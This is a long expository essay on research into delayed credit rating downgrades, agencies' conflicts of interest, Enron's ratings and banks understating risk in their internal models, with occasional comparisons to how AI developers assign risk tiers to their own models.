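| Cause | Delay to downgrades (years) | Delay to upgrades (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only at the long run | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Cautious policy on changes | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Quality and speed of the agency's information | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.79 |

(The working paper's summary table swaps the 0.42 and 0.32, but its text and detailed results support this order.) The minus sign means S&P acted on bad news about two months sooner than a model with the same horizon and caution. Altman and Rijken suggest that analysts watch a company more closely when they think a downgrade may be coming.

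S&P took 0.23 years longer to upgrade companies than to downgrade them, and the difference is a little over twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent. Upgrades please clients, so S&P had no commercial reason to make companies wait nine months for one. Slow rating changes alone are therefore poor evidence of a conflict of interest.

Comparing upgrades with downgrades cannot show whether a conflict of interest delayed the downgrades. Closer monitoring speeds up downgrades, and missing a default embarrasses an agency more than missing a recovery. An honest agency with these habits might have downgraded after three months, and a conflict of interest could account for the other three or four months of delay.

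The half-year figure probably also overstates how long investors went without a warning, because Altman and Rijken left out negative outlooks and watch lists. Some of the delay was also justified, because after a downgrade the one-year model's rating typically recovered about 15% of its largest fall within two years, so an agency that acted promptly would have overreacted. The method also covers only cases in which S&P eventually acted, so it doesn't credit S&P for ignoring the model's false alarms.

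The data are also old. In *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2016) studied corporate ratings from 2004 to 2013 and found that they ranked borrowers by risk significantly better after the crisis than before it. The delay in changing ratings may also have shortened, though better ranking doesn't prove it.

### One downgrade predicts another

If an agency corrects a rating only partly, the next change becomes easier to predict. Suppose a company's health has just fallen 1.8 notches below its rating, and the agency closes 70% of the gap, or 1.26 notches. The rating is still 0.54 notches too high. A further decline of 1.26 will bring another downgrade, while an upgrade would take an improvement of 0.54 + 1.8 = 2.34. If the company is equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance that the next change is another downgrade is

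2.34 ÷ (1.26 + 2.34) = 65%

which makes it nearly twice as likely as an upgrade. (This ignores the rounding of ratings to whole notches.)

Successive changes in real credit ratings tend to go in the same direction. Altman and Kao studied bonds issued between 1970 and 1985, and Löffler calculates from their results that this happened 1.75 times as often as a reversal, averaged over the groups they examined. Löffler's simulated agency produced about the same ratio, although it had no clients to protect.

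Counting runs in this way can mislead, because a highly rated company has more room to fall than to rise. *Analyzing rating transitions and rating drift with continuous observations* (Lando and Skødeberg, 2002) avoided this problem by comparing companies that had reached the same rating from different directions. It used S&P's records of 6,659 companies from 1981 to 1997. A company that had fallen to BBB was about 3.3 times as likely to drop another notch at any given time as one that had risen to BBB. Arriving by a downgrade significantly raised the rate of further downgrades in 14 of the 17 grades tested. For upgrades, there was a clear effect of this kind in only four.

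This fits poorly with the innocent explanation. The cautious policy that Altman and Rijken inferred should produce runs of upgrades too, since the agency corrects upgrades even less fully than downgrades. Lando and Skødeberg note that their results are consistent with agencies splitting a large downgrade into a series of mild ones, as an agency might do to spare its clients. Yet Altman and Rijken found runs of nearly equal strength in both directions. S&P's ratings drifted down by a further 0.30 notches on average in the quarters after a downgrade, and up by a further 0.27 after an upgrade. The evidence that runs occur only in downgrades is therefore mixed. Even if they do, the reason may be that agencies worry more about a mistaken downgrade than a mistaken upgrade.

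Delay can also lead to sudden large drops, which Kiff and colleagues found in through-the-cycle ratings. They tried a version in which borrowers had to withstand a harsher hypothetical crisis to earn a given grade. This solved about half of the problem, but analysts could still choose to delay changes.

Stable ratings need not be inaccurate. Kiff and Kisser (2024) later examined a large set of through-the-cycle ratings that banks made for internal use, and found no sign that stability reduced accuracy. The result may not apply to agencies, because banks have their own money at stake and can change a rating without necessarily attracting public attention. But it suggests that how much accuracy stable ratings lose depends on how the rater produces them.

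### Do users want slow ratings?

The agencies reply that their customers want stability. Cantor and Mann (2006), who worked at Moody's, set out the company's case in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*. They argue that rating reversals impose trading costs on investors and also harm borrowers. A company that suddenly finds it hard to borrow may shrink or even default, and correcting its rating later won't restore it.

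Investors disagree about how quickly ratings should change. Altman and Rijken report that Moody's considered faster and larger rating changes in January 2002, then dropped the idea after consulting investors, companies and financial authorities. A survey by the Association for Financial Professionals that year suggested support for faster changes. In an earlier survey, 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes would probably reverse within a year. The answers may depend on who is asked, since a fund with rules tied to ratings has more reason to want stability than one that does its own research.

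Cantor and Mann also tested how much accuracy ratings lose by being stable. They compared Moody's ratings of 2,820 companies between 1999 and 2005 with grades calculated from share prices. Their accuracy ratio is 0% if a rating system ranks borrowers no better than chance and 100% if it ranks every company that defaults below every company that doesn't. For defaults within a year, the share-price grades scored 84.6% and Moody's ratings slightly over 80%. But the share-price grades changed 18 times as often. Only about 14% of companies kept the same share-price grade for a year, while 78% kept the same Moody's rating.

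Cantor and Mann then smoothed the share-price grades by leaving each one unchanged until it was five notches out of date. The smoothed grades were about as stable as Moody's ratings and slightly less accurate. Moody's analysts were therefore getting good accuracy for the level of stability they had chosen, though this doesn't show that they had chosen the right level. Cantor and Mann concede that share-price grades might compare better with Moody's ratings if they were smoothed in a cleverer way.

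They also found that, for any given level of accuracy, acting at once on large gaps produced more stable grades than waiting to see whether a gap lasted. Some AI developers may want to see an alarming test result repeated before they raise a model's tier. That seems reasonable if the result is only just over the threshold, but the credit data give little support for waiting when it is far over.

How much the delay harms investors depends on how far ahead they look. Altman and Rijken estimate that the long horizon and the cautious policy each take 4 percentage points off the accuracy ratio for defaults within a year, while the agency's better information adds back 2. For defaults within six years, the agency's accuracy ratio is about a percentage point higher than the model's. In *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?*, Löffler found that Moody's ratings could predict, up to three years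 ahead, changes in default estimates based on share prices, so the long-run view contains real information. Löffler was testing sceptics' suspicion that agencies use "through the cycle" as an excuse for reviewing ratings too rarely.

Investors who find ratings too slow can use faster measures alongside them. When Altman and Rijken combined S&P's ratings with scores from a statistical model, the combination predicted defaults within three years better than either did alone. AI models have no share price of their own, and outsiders usually cannot run the developer's most sensitive tests. A slow tier decision therefore leaves the public with fewer alternatives than a slow credit rating leaves investors.

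### Enron

Moody's and S&P both rated the American energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The agencies' officials explained the delay to a Senate committee the following March.

Enron had spent years lobbying for better ratings. Moody's raised it from Baa2 to Baa1 in March 2000, after the company supplied what its executives called "kitchen sink" disclosure (Diaz, 2002, *Testimony of John Diaz*). Much of that information turned out to be false or incomplete. S&P refused to upgrade Enron but kept it at BBB+, the equivalent of Baa1, from December 1995 until November 2001 (Barone, 2002, *Testimony of Ronald M. Barone*). Most of the change in Enron's ratings then came within six weeks.

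| Date in 2001 | What happened | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Enron announces a quarterly loss of $618 million | Baa1, on review for downgrade | BBB+ |
| 25 October | S&P warns of a possible downgrade | Baa1, on review | BBB+, negative outlook |
| 29 October to 1 November | Both agencies downgrade by one notch | Baa2 | BBB |
| 8 to 9 November | Enron restates its earnings and plans a merger with a rival, Dynegy | Baa3 | BBB− |
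| 28 November | The merger is failing | B2 | B− |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy | | |

Moody's and S&P lowered Enron's rating one notch at a time to the lowest investment grade and held it there. Then, on a single day, Moody's cut it by five notches and S&P by six. Investors had lost confidence well before that. Lieberman (2002), who chaired the committee, pointed out that Enron's shares fell to $8.41 on 8 November and to just over a dollar by 28 November.

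Enron's deceit can explain why the agencies were slow before mid-October, but not everything that happened afterwards. Diaz testified that on 8 November Moody's had already decided to downgrade Enron to Ba2, which is junk. When Moody's called to tell Enron, Enron replied that the merger was about to bring in up to $1 billion more in new capital. Moody's held back its press release and announced a cut to Baa3 the next day. It also lowered Enron's short-term rating to a speculative grade, so investors had some warning, but the long-term rating didn't reach junk for another 20 days.

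Enron's fees are unlikely to explain why Moody's delayed the downgrade. Moody's earned over 85% of its revenue from the issuers it rated, but less than a quarter of one percent came from Enron. A junk rating would have had much larger consequences, because clauses in the merger and its financing would have let Dynegy and the banks withdraw if Enron lost its investment grade. The downgrade could therefore have destroyed the deal that was supposed to justify the higher rating. The parties agreed to remove those clauses only after Moody's had made its call. Some powerful people also had an interest in the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them* (2002) covered senators' questions about calls to Moody's involving the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange and an executive of Citigroup, which had lent Enron hundreds of millions of dollars. Diaz said nothing came of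 the calls.

Rating statistics would not have revealed that Moody's decided on 8 November to give Enron a junk rating, then held it back after talking to the company. In quarterly data like Altman and Rijken's, Enron's downgrades that autumn count as one large, fairly prompt change because they all fall within the same three months. The public needed testimony from someone who knew what had happened inside the agency to learn of the decision and the delay.

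## Comparisons and natural experiments: does the rater's paymaster affect timing?

Moody's earned too little from Enron for fees to explain why it held back the downgrade, but a single case is weak evidence about whether payment affects timing in general. The ideal test would compare two agencies with the same analysts and rules, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, to see which downgraded first. Nobody has run that test, so economists have compared agencies that already differ in who pays them, studied what happened when an agency's incentives changed, and compared downgrades that would cost the borrower a lot with downgrades that would cost it little. The last comparison gives the best evidence that a conflict of interest causes delay.

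### Too high or too late

Most of this research measures whether ratings are too high, which is not quite the same as whether they change too late. Suppose a borrower's correct rating falls one notch every three months and then rises one notch. One agency always gives the correct rating, but three months late. Another reacts at once, but always rates the borrower one notch too high. The two agencies give the same ratings during the decline, but when the borrower recovers, the first rates it too low and the second still rates it too high.

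| | January | April | July | October | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's true grade | BBB+ | BBB | BBB− | BB+ | BBB− |
| Late agency | BBB+ | BBB+ | BBB | BBB− | BB+ |
| Generous agency | A− | BBB+ | BBB | BBB− | BBB |

From April to October the two agencies publish identical ratings, and both still rate the borrower investment grade even though it has become junk. Their ratings differ again only when the borrower recovers, because the late agency's rating is then too low.

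Inflated ratings are therefore indirect evidence of delay, since a generous agency also downgrades late. Generosity and slowness are even harder to tell apart with AI models, because there is seldom a recovery to observe. A developer that interprets its threshold too generously and one that interprets it correctly but acts slowly would both announce a tier increase late.

### Agencies that investors pay

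Egan-Jones Ratings is a small American agency that charges investors instead of borrowers. Johnson compared its ratings with S&P's in *An examination of rating agencies' actions around the investment-grade boundary*. When the large agencies downgraded companies from BBB−, the lowest investment grade, they tended to cut the rating by more notches in one day than when they downgraded from neighbouring grades. S&P's moves from BBB− followed similar moves by Egan-Jones, so at least some of these companies seem to have weakened before S&P acted. The severe harm that a junk rating itself can do to some companies therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the larger downgrades.

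This looks like a delay in downgrading companies below investment grade, but S&P may have accepted a higher risk of default at the bottom of BBB− than Egan-Jones did. In that case, S&P was lenient at that boundary rather than slow to downgrade.

The two agencies differed in more than who paid them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, certifies some rating agencies, and many regulations and contracts refer to certified ratings. S&P was certified and Egan-Jones was not, so S&P had more reason to avoid false alarms, regardless of who paid it.

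Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman compared Egan-Jones with Moody's and favoured this explanation (described in Stanford GSB, 2005). They found that Moody's, the certified agency, was generally more conservative, as they would expect of ratings written into contracts, while Egan-Jones's ratings suited investors who wanted information. Egan-Jones gained certification in December 2007 and remained quicker than Moody's, which suggests that certification is not the whole reason, although contracts may still have relied mainly on the larger agencies.

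In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to identify default risk. The researchers tried to account for caution by adjusting for Moody's aversion to volatile ratings, but Moody's still lagged. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking borrowers by risk. This is closer to a test of conflict of interest, but any caution the adjustment missed would look like conflict of interest. Rapid Ratings may also have had better methods.

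Later research makes the payment model look less important. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) tested whether rating changes by investor-paid agencies predicted those by the large issuer-paid agencies, and vice versa, before and after American regulators reformed the industry between 2002 and 2006. The investor-paid agencies had moved first, but their lead shrank, and after 2002 each group's changes helped to predict the other's. The large agencies charged issuers throughout, so how they were paid cannot alone explain how far they lagged.

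Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was less strict, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, something other than who pays must account for much of the difference in rating levels. The results on timing were more consistent. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

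S&P can be strict on average and still favour particular borrowers. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* looked at companies that S&P rated more highly than an investor-paid agency did. These companies were riskier than others with the same S&P rating, so inflated ratings explain part of the disagreement.

Investor-paid agencies also have conflicts of interest. A downgrade loses money for clients who own the bond and makes money for those who have bet against it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants tilted their ratings towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Investor-paid agencies are therefore a useful but not neutral benchmark for issuer-paid ones.

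### When an agency's incentives changed

Following one agency through a change in its incentives avoids some of these problems, because its methods and legal status mostly stay the same. S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers. Moody's had made the same switch in 1970, so *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) could use Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark.

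*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest should matter most.

That is good evidence that payment affects the level of ratings, but it doesn't show that S&P became slower. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found instead that Moody's and S&P became more accurate and more timely at predicting default after they adopted issuer-pay, relative to agencies that investors paid. This would mean that S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative.

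Issuer fees may have paid for more analysts or brought the agencies closer to companies' managers. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) also suggests that firms would be unlikely to keep paying for their own ratings, given the arrangement's known drawbacks, unless it had economic benefits. The conflict of interest could make an agency slower to announce bad news while the fees made it quicker to discover it, and the study would measure only the net effect.

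Bond issuers continued to pay for Moody's ratings after its ownership changed. Moody's was a division of the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separately listed company and its executives' wealth came to depend more closely on its share price. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, studied 8,505 new corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P rated. On average, Moody's was 0.30 notches stricter than S&P from 1995 to 1999 and 0.29 notches more generous from 2001 to 2005. S&P's standards did not change noticeably, so nearly all of the shift came from Moody's.

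The shift was larger for companies that issued a lot of bonds or complex mortgage products, and Moody's higher ratings did not predict fewer defaults. A former head of compliance at Moody's testified that a senior executive had asked how much revenue compliance had brought in that quarter, then answered "Nothing" himself. Moody's chief executive said he saw no particular difference in culture after the listing.

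Caution about changing ratings is unlikely to explain these results. Löffler's finding that shareholders punish rating reversals suggests that a listed agency might change its ratings more slowly, but a new bond has no earlier rating to reverse. However, Moody's listed only once, so the shift could instead reflect some other change at the company around 2000. The shift was still nearly half a notch when Kedia and colleagues compared only 1999 with 2001, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule it out. In later work, Kedia and Rajgopal found that Moody's was also more favourable than S&P towards companies in which Moody's two large, stable shareholders had important stakes.

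Kedia and colleagues also wanted to test timing, but had trouble matching the agencies' decisions. Moody's may downgrade a bond by two notches in July, while S&P reaches the same grade in two steps, in May and September, so neither agency is clearly first. They therefore measured the share of each year for which Moody's had the higher rating, minus the share for which S&P did. This difference rose by 30 percentage points after the listing. Moody's could have produced that result by downgrading later, rating everything more generously, or both.

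More competition for issuers' business could also tempt agencies to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth in a market long dominated by Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to bond yields, and predicted default less well. Delay may partly explain the poorer predictions, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. Fitch may also have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway.

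The effect of competition also depends on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

### Downgrades that cost the client money

In 2005 the Walt Disney Company took out a bank loan of up to $2.25 billion whose interest rate would rise if Disney's credit rating fell far enough. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed the rate. A further downgrade to A− would have added a hundredth of a percentage point, or up to $225,000 a year. An agency that considered only Disney's finances would have no reason to treat the two downgrades differently, but one that wanted to keep Disney happy would be slower to make the second.

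*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) applies this idea to 1,988 loans made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. The interest schedules are uneven, so the cost of the next downgrade changes as a company's rating changes. This let Herpfer and Maturana compare each company with itself at other times, while allowing for its current rating, debts, profits and size. When the next downgrade would raise the interest rate by an extra 0.12 percentage points (one standard deviation), the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter from the average of 2.57%. Among companies that the agencies did downgrade, the downgrade came 155 days later when it carried the same extra cost.

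They also tested several innocent explanations:

- **Hidden bad news.** Companies with more to lose may conceal their problems better. But when commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble, and the agencies mainly downgraded those for which a downgrade was cheap.
- **Fear of the junk boundary.** The effect was no stronger at BBB− than at other grades.
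- **Fear of reversal.** An agency that took extra care over costly downgrades should have to reverse fewer of them. Herpfer and Maturana found no such pattern.
- **Features of the companies.** Some loans tie the interest rate to accounting ratios instead of credit ratings. Steeper interest schedules on these loans did not go with fewer downgrades.

The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate and when the client was likely to bring the agency more business. It persisted after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage products.

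The banks that made the loans appear to have expected this. They charged higher initial interest on loans with steeper schedules, by about 6% of the average margin for each standard deviation of steepness, and were more likely to sell them. Later buyers demanded less compensation, so the least informed investors probably lost the most.

An agency might still spare a borrower a downgrade out of concern for its survival. The best evidence against this explanation would be that agencies also grant upgrades more readily when they save the client money, since an upgrade hurts no borrower. Herpfer and Maturana found some sign of this, but the result was statistically weak in their main tests. Their figure of 155 days runs from the date of the loan, so it includes time when the company was still healthy and does not measure how long the agency waited after the company had weakened.

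Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P and reached a different conclusion. They found that conflicts of interest had no important influence on rating changes, and that the agencies seemed to act mainly to protect their reputations. Their test used bond prices. When an agency delays a downgrade, investors have time to discover the bad news themselves, and the bond's price falls before the downgrade. If agencies delay to protect their clients, this early fall should be largest where they have the most to gain from protecting them.

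Their result makes it hard to believe that agencies routinely delay downgrades to please their best customers. It is weaker evidence about a conflict that affects all customers equally, because the test only measures differences between them. The test also doesn't compare a company's expensive downgrades with its cheap ones, which Herpfer and Maturana's does. Both findings could be right if agencies normally protect their reputations but delay a downgrade when it would cost the client money and is unlikely to attract much attention.

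### How much of the delay conflict explains

None of these studies divides the average delay into caution and conflict, but Herpfer and Maturana's figures allow a rough estimate. The average downgrade in their sample would have raised the interest rate by 0.137 percentage points, or 1.13 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional to the cost, removing that cost would raise the quarterly chance of a downgrade by 1.13 × 0.67 = 0.76 percentage points, from 2.57% to 3.33%. The conflict therefore cuts the chance by

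0.76 ÷ 3.33 = 23%.

If an agency has the same chance each month of making a downgrade that is due, cutting that chance by 23% makes the average wait 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3 times as long. Altman and Rijken put the average wait for an S&P downgrade at 0.56 years, or 6.7 months. Without the conflict it would be about 5.2 months, so the conflict would account for about a month and a half.

Herpfer and Maturana's comparison gives an effect about twice as large when restricted to changes during the life of a single loan. The same calculation then attributes 39% of the wait, or 2.6 months, to conflict of interest. These estimates combine two samples from different periods, and assume that conflict of interest affects downgrades that are due as much as downgrades in general. They also apply to companies whose loans depend on their ratings. A downgrade often costs other companies less, so the share of the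 wait due to conflict of interest is probably smaller for them.

Conflicts of interest therefore probably cause a minority of the average delay in corporate credit ratings, while caution and a long horizon cause most of it. Their share seems to grow with the cost of the downgrade to the rated company. This pattern is less reassuring for AI than the average is, because raising a tier can be very costly to the developer that makes the decision. The agency in the loan study did not pay the extra interest and risked only some of its client's goodwill.

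### Whether an independent rival helps

Changing how every agency is paid would be hard, but one competitor without the conflict of interest might be enough to make the others update their ratings sooner. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. S&P's ratings then became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes conveyed more information. Investors apparently noticed, since according to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes.

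Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. If it began covering them just as investors were becoming worried, S&P might have paid closer attention anyway. Egan-Jones's coverage may also have helped S&P learn of problems sooner, as well as making them more embarrassing to ignore. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began rating their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings. Coverage by S&P had no such effect.

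Similarly, after an agency funded partly by investors entered the Chinese market in 2010, the established agencies became more willing to downgrade companies that the new agency also covered. Competition can also come from stock market analysts. *Do Security Analysts Discipline Credit Rating Agencies?* (Fong, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that credit ratings became more optimistic for companies that lost some of their analysts for reasons unconnected with the companies themselves.

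The contrast with Fitch suggests that the kind of competitor matters. Fitch gave issuers another place to buy a rating, and the older agencies' ratings became more generous. Egan-Jones and the analysts had no rating to sell to issuers, but they could expose inflated ones because listed companies' accounts and share prices are public. The evidence behind an AI developer's tier is often private.

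## When the rated party sets its own rating: banks' internal risk models

AI developers set the risk tiers of their own models. Large banks are a closer parallel than rating agencies, which may have conflicts of interest but grade somebody else's debt. International rules let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and a bank that reports more risk must fund itself with more of its shareholders' money. Three teams of economists have checked these estimates, and each found that banks report less risk when they have more to gain from doing so.

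### How a risk estimate becomes a cost

A bank lends partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which belongs to its shareholders. Capital absorbs losses when loans go bad, but bankers generally consider it an expensive way to fund a loan. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules, sets the minimum for each loan:

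capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Under the committee's first rules, from 1988, an ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%. The bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent, however safe the borrower was, so it had a reason to prefer risky borrowers who paid more interest. The second set of rules, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007. A bank with its supervisor's approval could calculate the risk weight from its own estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Other banks stayed on the "standardised approach", which kept the 100% weight for companies without a credit rating.

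The Saudi central bank publishes worked values of the formula in SAMA's *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022). For a typical company loan they give these capital charges:

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital per €100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 17.47% | €1.40 |
| 0.10% | 26.36% | €2.11 |
| 1.00% | 82.06% | €6.56 |
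| 2.00% | 102.09% | €8.17 |

Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a manufacturer. If its analysts put the chance of default at 2%, the bank needs €817,000 of capital. At 1%, it needs €656,000, so the original €817,000 would support 24% more lending. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, where lowering the estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the capital requirement by a third.

### Two estimates of the same borrower

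German banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time, because supervisors had to approve the model behind each group. For several years, a company could therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of default within a year, even though the estimate determined required capital at only one of them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to compare estimates at the 45 German banks that adopted internal models, with data from 2008 to 2012.

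Banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. For the median loan, correcting an underestimate of that size would raise the capital charge by 12.5% to 17.5%. Each year, companies defaulted on loans where the estimate determined capital more often than the banks had predicted, while the predictions for other loans were about right or slightly too high.

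Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans under the new rules by the banks' estimates and compared each group with what happened.

| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults ÷ estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, as reported | Capital if based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
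| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

On these figures the banks were €34.7 billion short of capital, or 76% of what they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The errors are largest where they reduce required capital most. But honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern too, because when loans are sorted by estimated risk, many that a bank underestimated by accident fall into the lowest group. The comparison of the same company at two banks avoids this problem and is better evidence of how much the incentive mattered.

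The understatement came mainly from new loans. Banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. When an existing loan moved to the new rules and the bank reassessed the borrower, the estimate did not change significantly. Supervisors would have noticed a sudden fall in estimates for existing loans, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a loan officer had played down doubts about a new borrower's management.

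Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of 15 very large banks that lent jointly to the same American borrowers between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A one percentage point drop in a bank's main capital ratio was associated with a drop of 0.07 percentage points in its estimated probability of default.

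Banks with little capital might estimate lower risk because their managers are more optimistic, so Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's risk estimates were still lower when its capital was lower. The effect was stronger for large loans, which affect capital more, and weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about which outsiders know more. Because these results concern differences between banks, they would not reveal any understatement shared by all 15. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusion.

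### Risk reports in a crisis

Loans take months or years to go bad, but a bank learns its trading losses every day. Banks report a "value at risk", usually the loss they expect to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank estimates this figure correctly, its losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often.

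Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 per quarter. Banks had 1.17 more breaches in quarters they began with unusually little capital (one standard deviation less), after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for market-wide turmoil. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

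They also found a sign of delay. Banks should raise their value-at-risk estimates after markets become more volatile, but banks with little capital raised theirs less than other banks did, despite the fresh evidence of danger. The lending studies mostly show estimates that were too low rather than late.

Regulators penalise a bank for repeated breaches. A bank with up to four in a year is in the "green" zone. The fifth moves it into the "yellow" zone, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, and the tenth moves it into the "red" zone. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank's model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, but the bank's incentives change sharply. After the fifth breach, a bank has less to lose from another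 because it has already incurred much of the penalty.

### Ignorance or reluctance

Rare events are hard to estimate, and some of these errors were surely honest. Banks averaged 0.09 breaches per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when models failed across the industry during the financial crisis. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks disagreed widely about the same borrowers but that only a few were systematically high or low, so much of the disagreement was probably noise.

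Ignorance doesn't explain why the errors follow the banks' incentives. A bank that lacks skill should make mistakes in both directions, and should make them whether or not it is short of capital. The German banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, about 8.8% on average against 7.9% on the others, so somebody at those banks seems to have known that the loans were risky. (Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of their sample.)

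A bank can understate risk without anyone lying. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic estimate can offer the best terms and is likely to win the business, so its loans will be riskier than it thinks. A loan officer may also leave out a vague worry because nobody asks about it. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out such unconscious effects, though they think the interest rates suggest that the banks knew of the risk. The bank has too little capital in either case, so the distinction matters little to a supervisor.

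Japanese officials faced a similar choice in public after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs up to level 7, and the country where an accident happens assigns the grade. In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency assigned it, and that agency belonged to a ministry that also promoted nuclear power.

| Date in 2011 | Grade |
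|---|---|
| 12 March | Japan assigns level 4 |
| 15 March | France's nuclear safety authority puts the accident at level 6 |
| 18 March | Japan raises its grade to level 5 |
| 12 April | Japan raises its grade to level 7, the same as Chernobyl |

Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March. The delay was partly due to a lack of information, because the earthquake and tsunami had knocked out power and instruments, and officials had to estimate the release with computer models. But the French authority had less information and still came closer to the final grade within four days of the accident. Seiji Shiroya, a member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, said in April that the early estimates had large margins of error, and also that announcing level 7 immediately could have caused panic.

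The higher grade would not have obliged Japan to do anything. On 12 March, while the accident was still rated level 4, the government ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. Fear of public alarm can therefore make officials reluctant to raise a grade even when the higher grade requires no action from them. This is only one accident, however, and Japan's safety agency may have raised the grade in steps because it wanted firm figures before comparing Fukushima with Chernobyl.

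### How supervisors responded

Supervisors relied first on approving the models. A German bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. It then had to check the model annually and adjust it if its estimates did not fit later defaults. The banks that Behn and colleagues studied had passed these examinations and still underestimated defaults. Supervisors examined hundreds of models separately and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

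Understatement of risk is hard to prove when a supervisor checks one model at a time. Suppose the true default rate among a bank's borrowers is 1% a year and the bank reports 0.78%, which is 22% too low. The supervisor would need about 11,000 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test, even if defaults were independent. In a recession many companies fail together, so the bank can blame the extra defaults on bad luck.

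Comparing banks with each other is quicker because it doesn't require waiting for defaults. American supervisors expanded their programme for large shared loans in 2009 so they could compare banks' estimates for common borrowers. Plosser and Santos, who used these data, warn that banks might respond by reporting what they expect other banks to report. The estimates would then agree without being more accurate.

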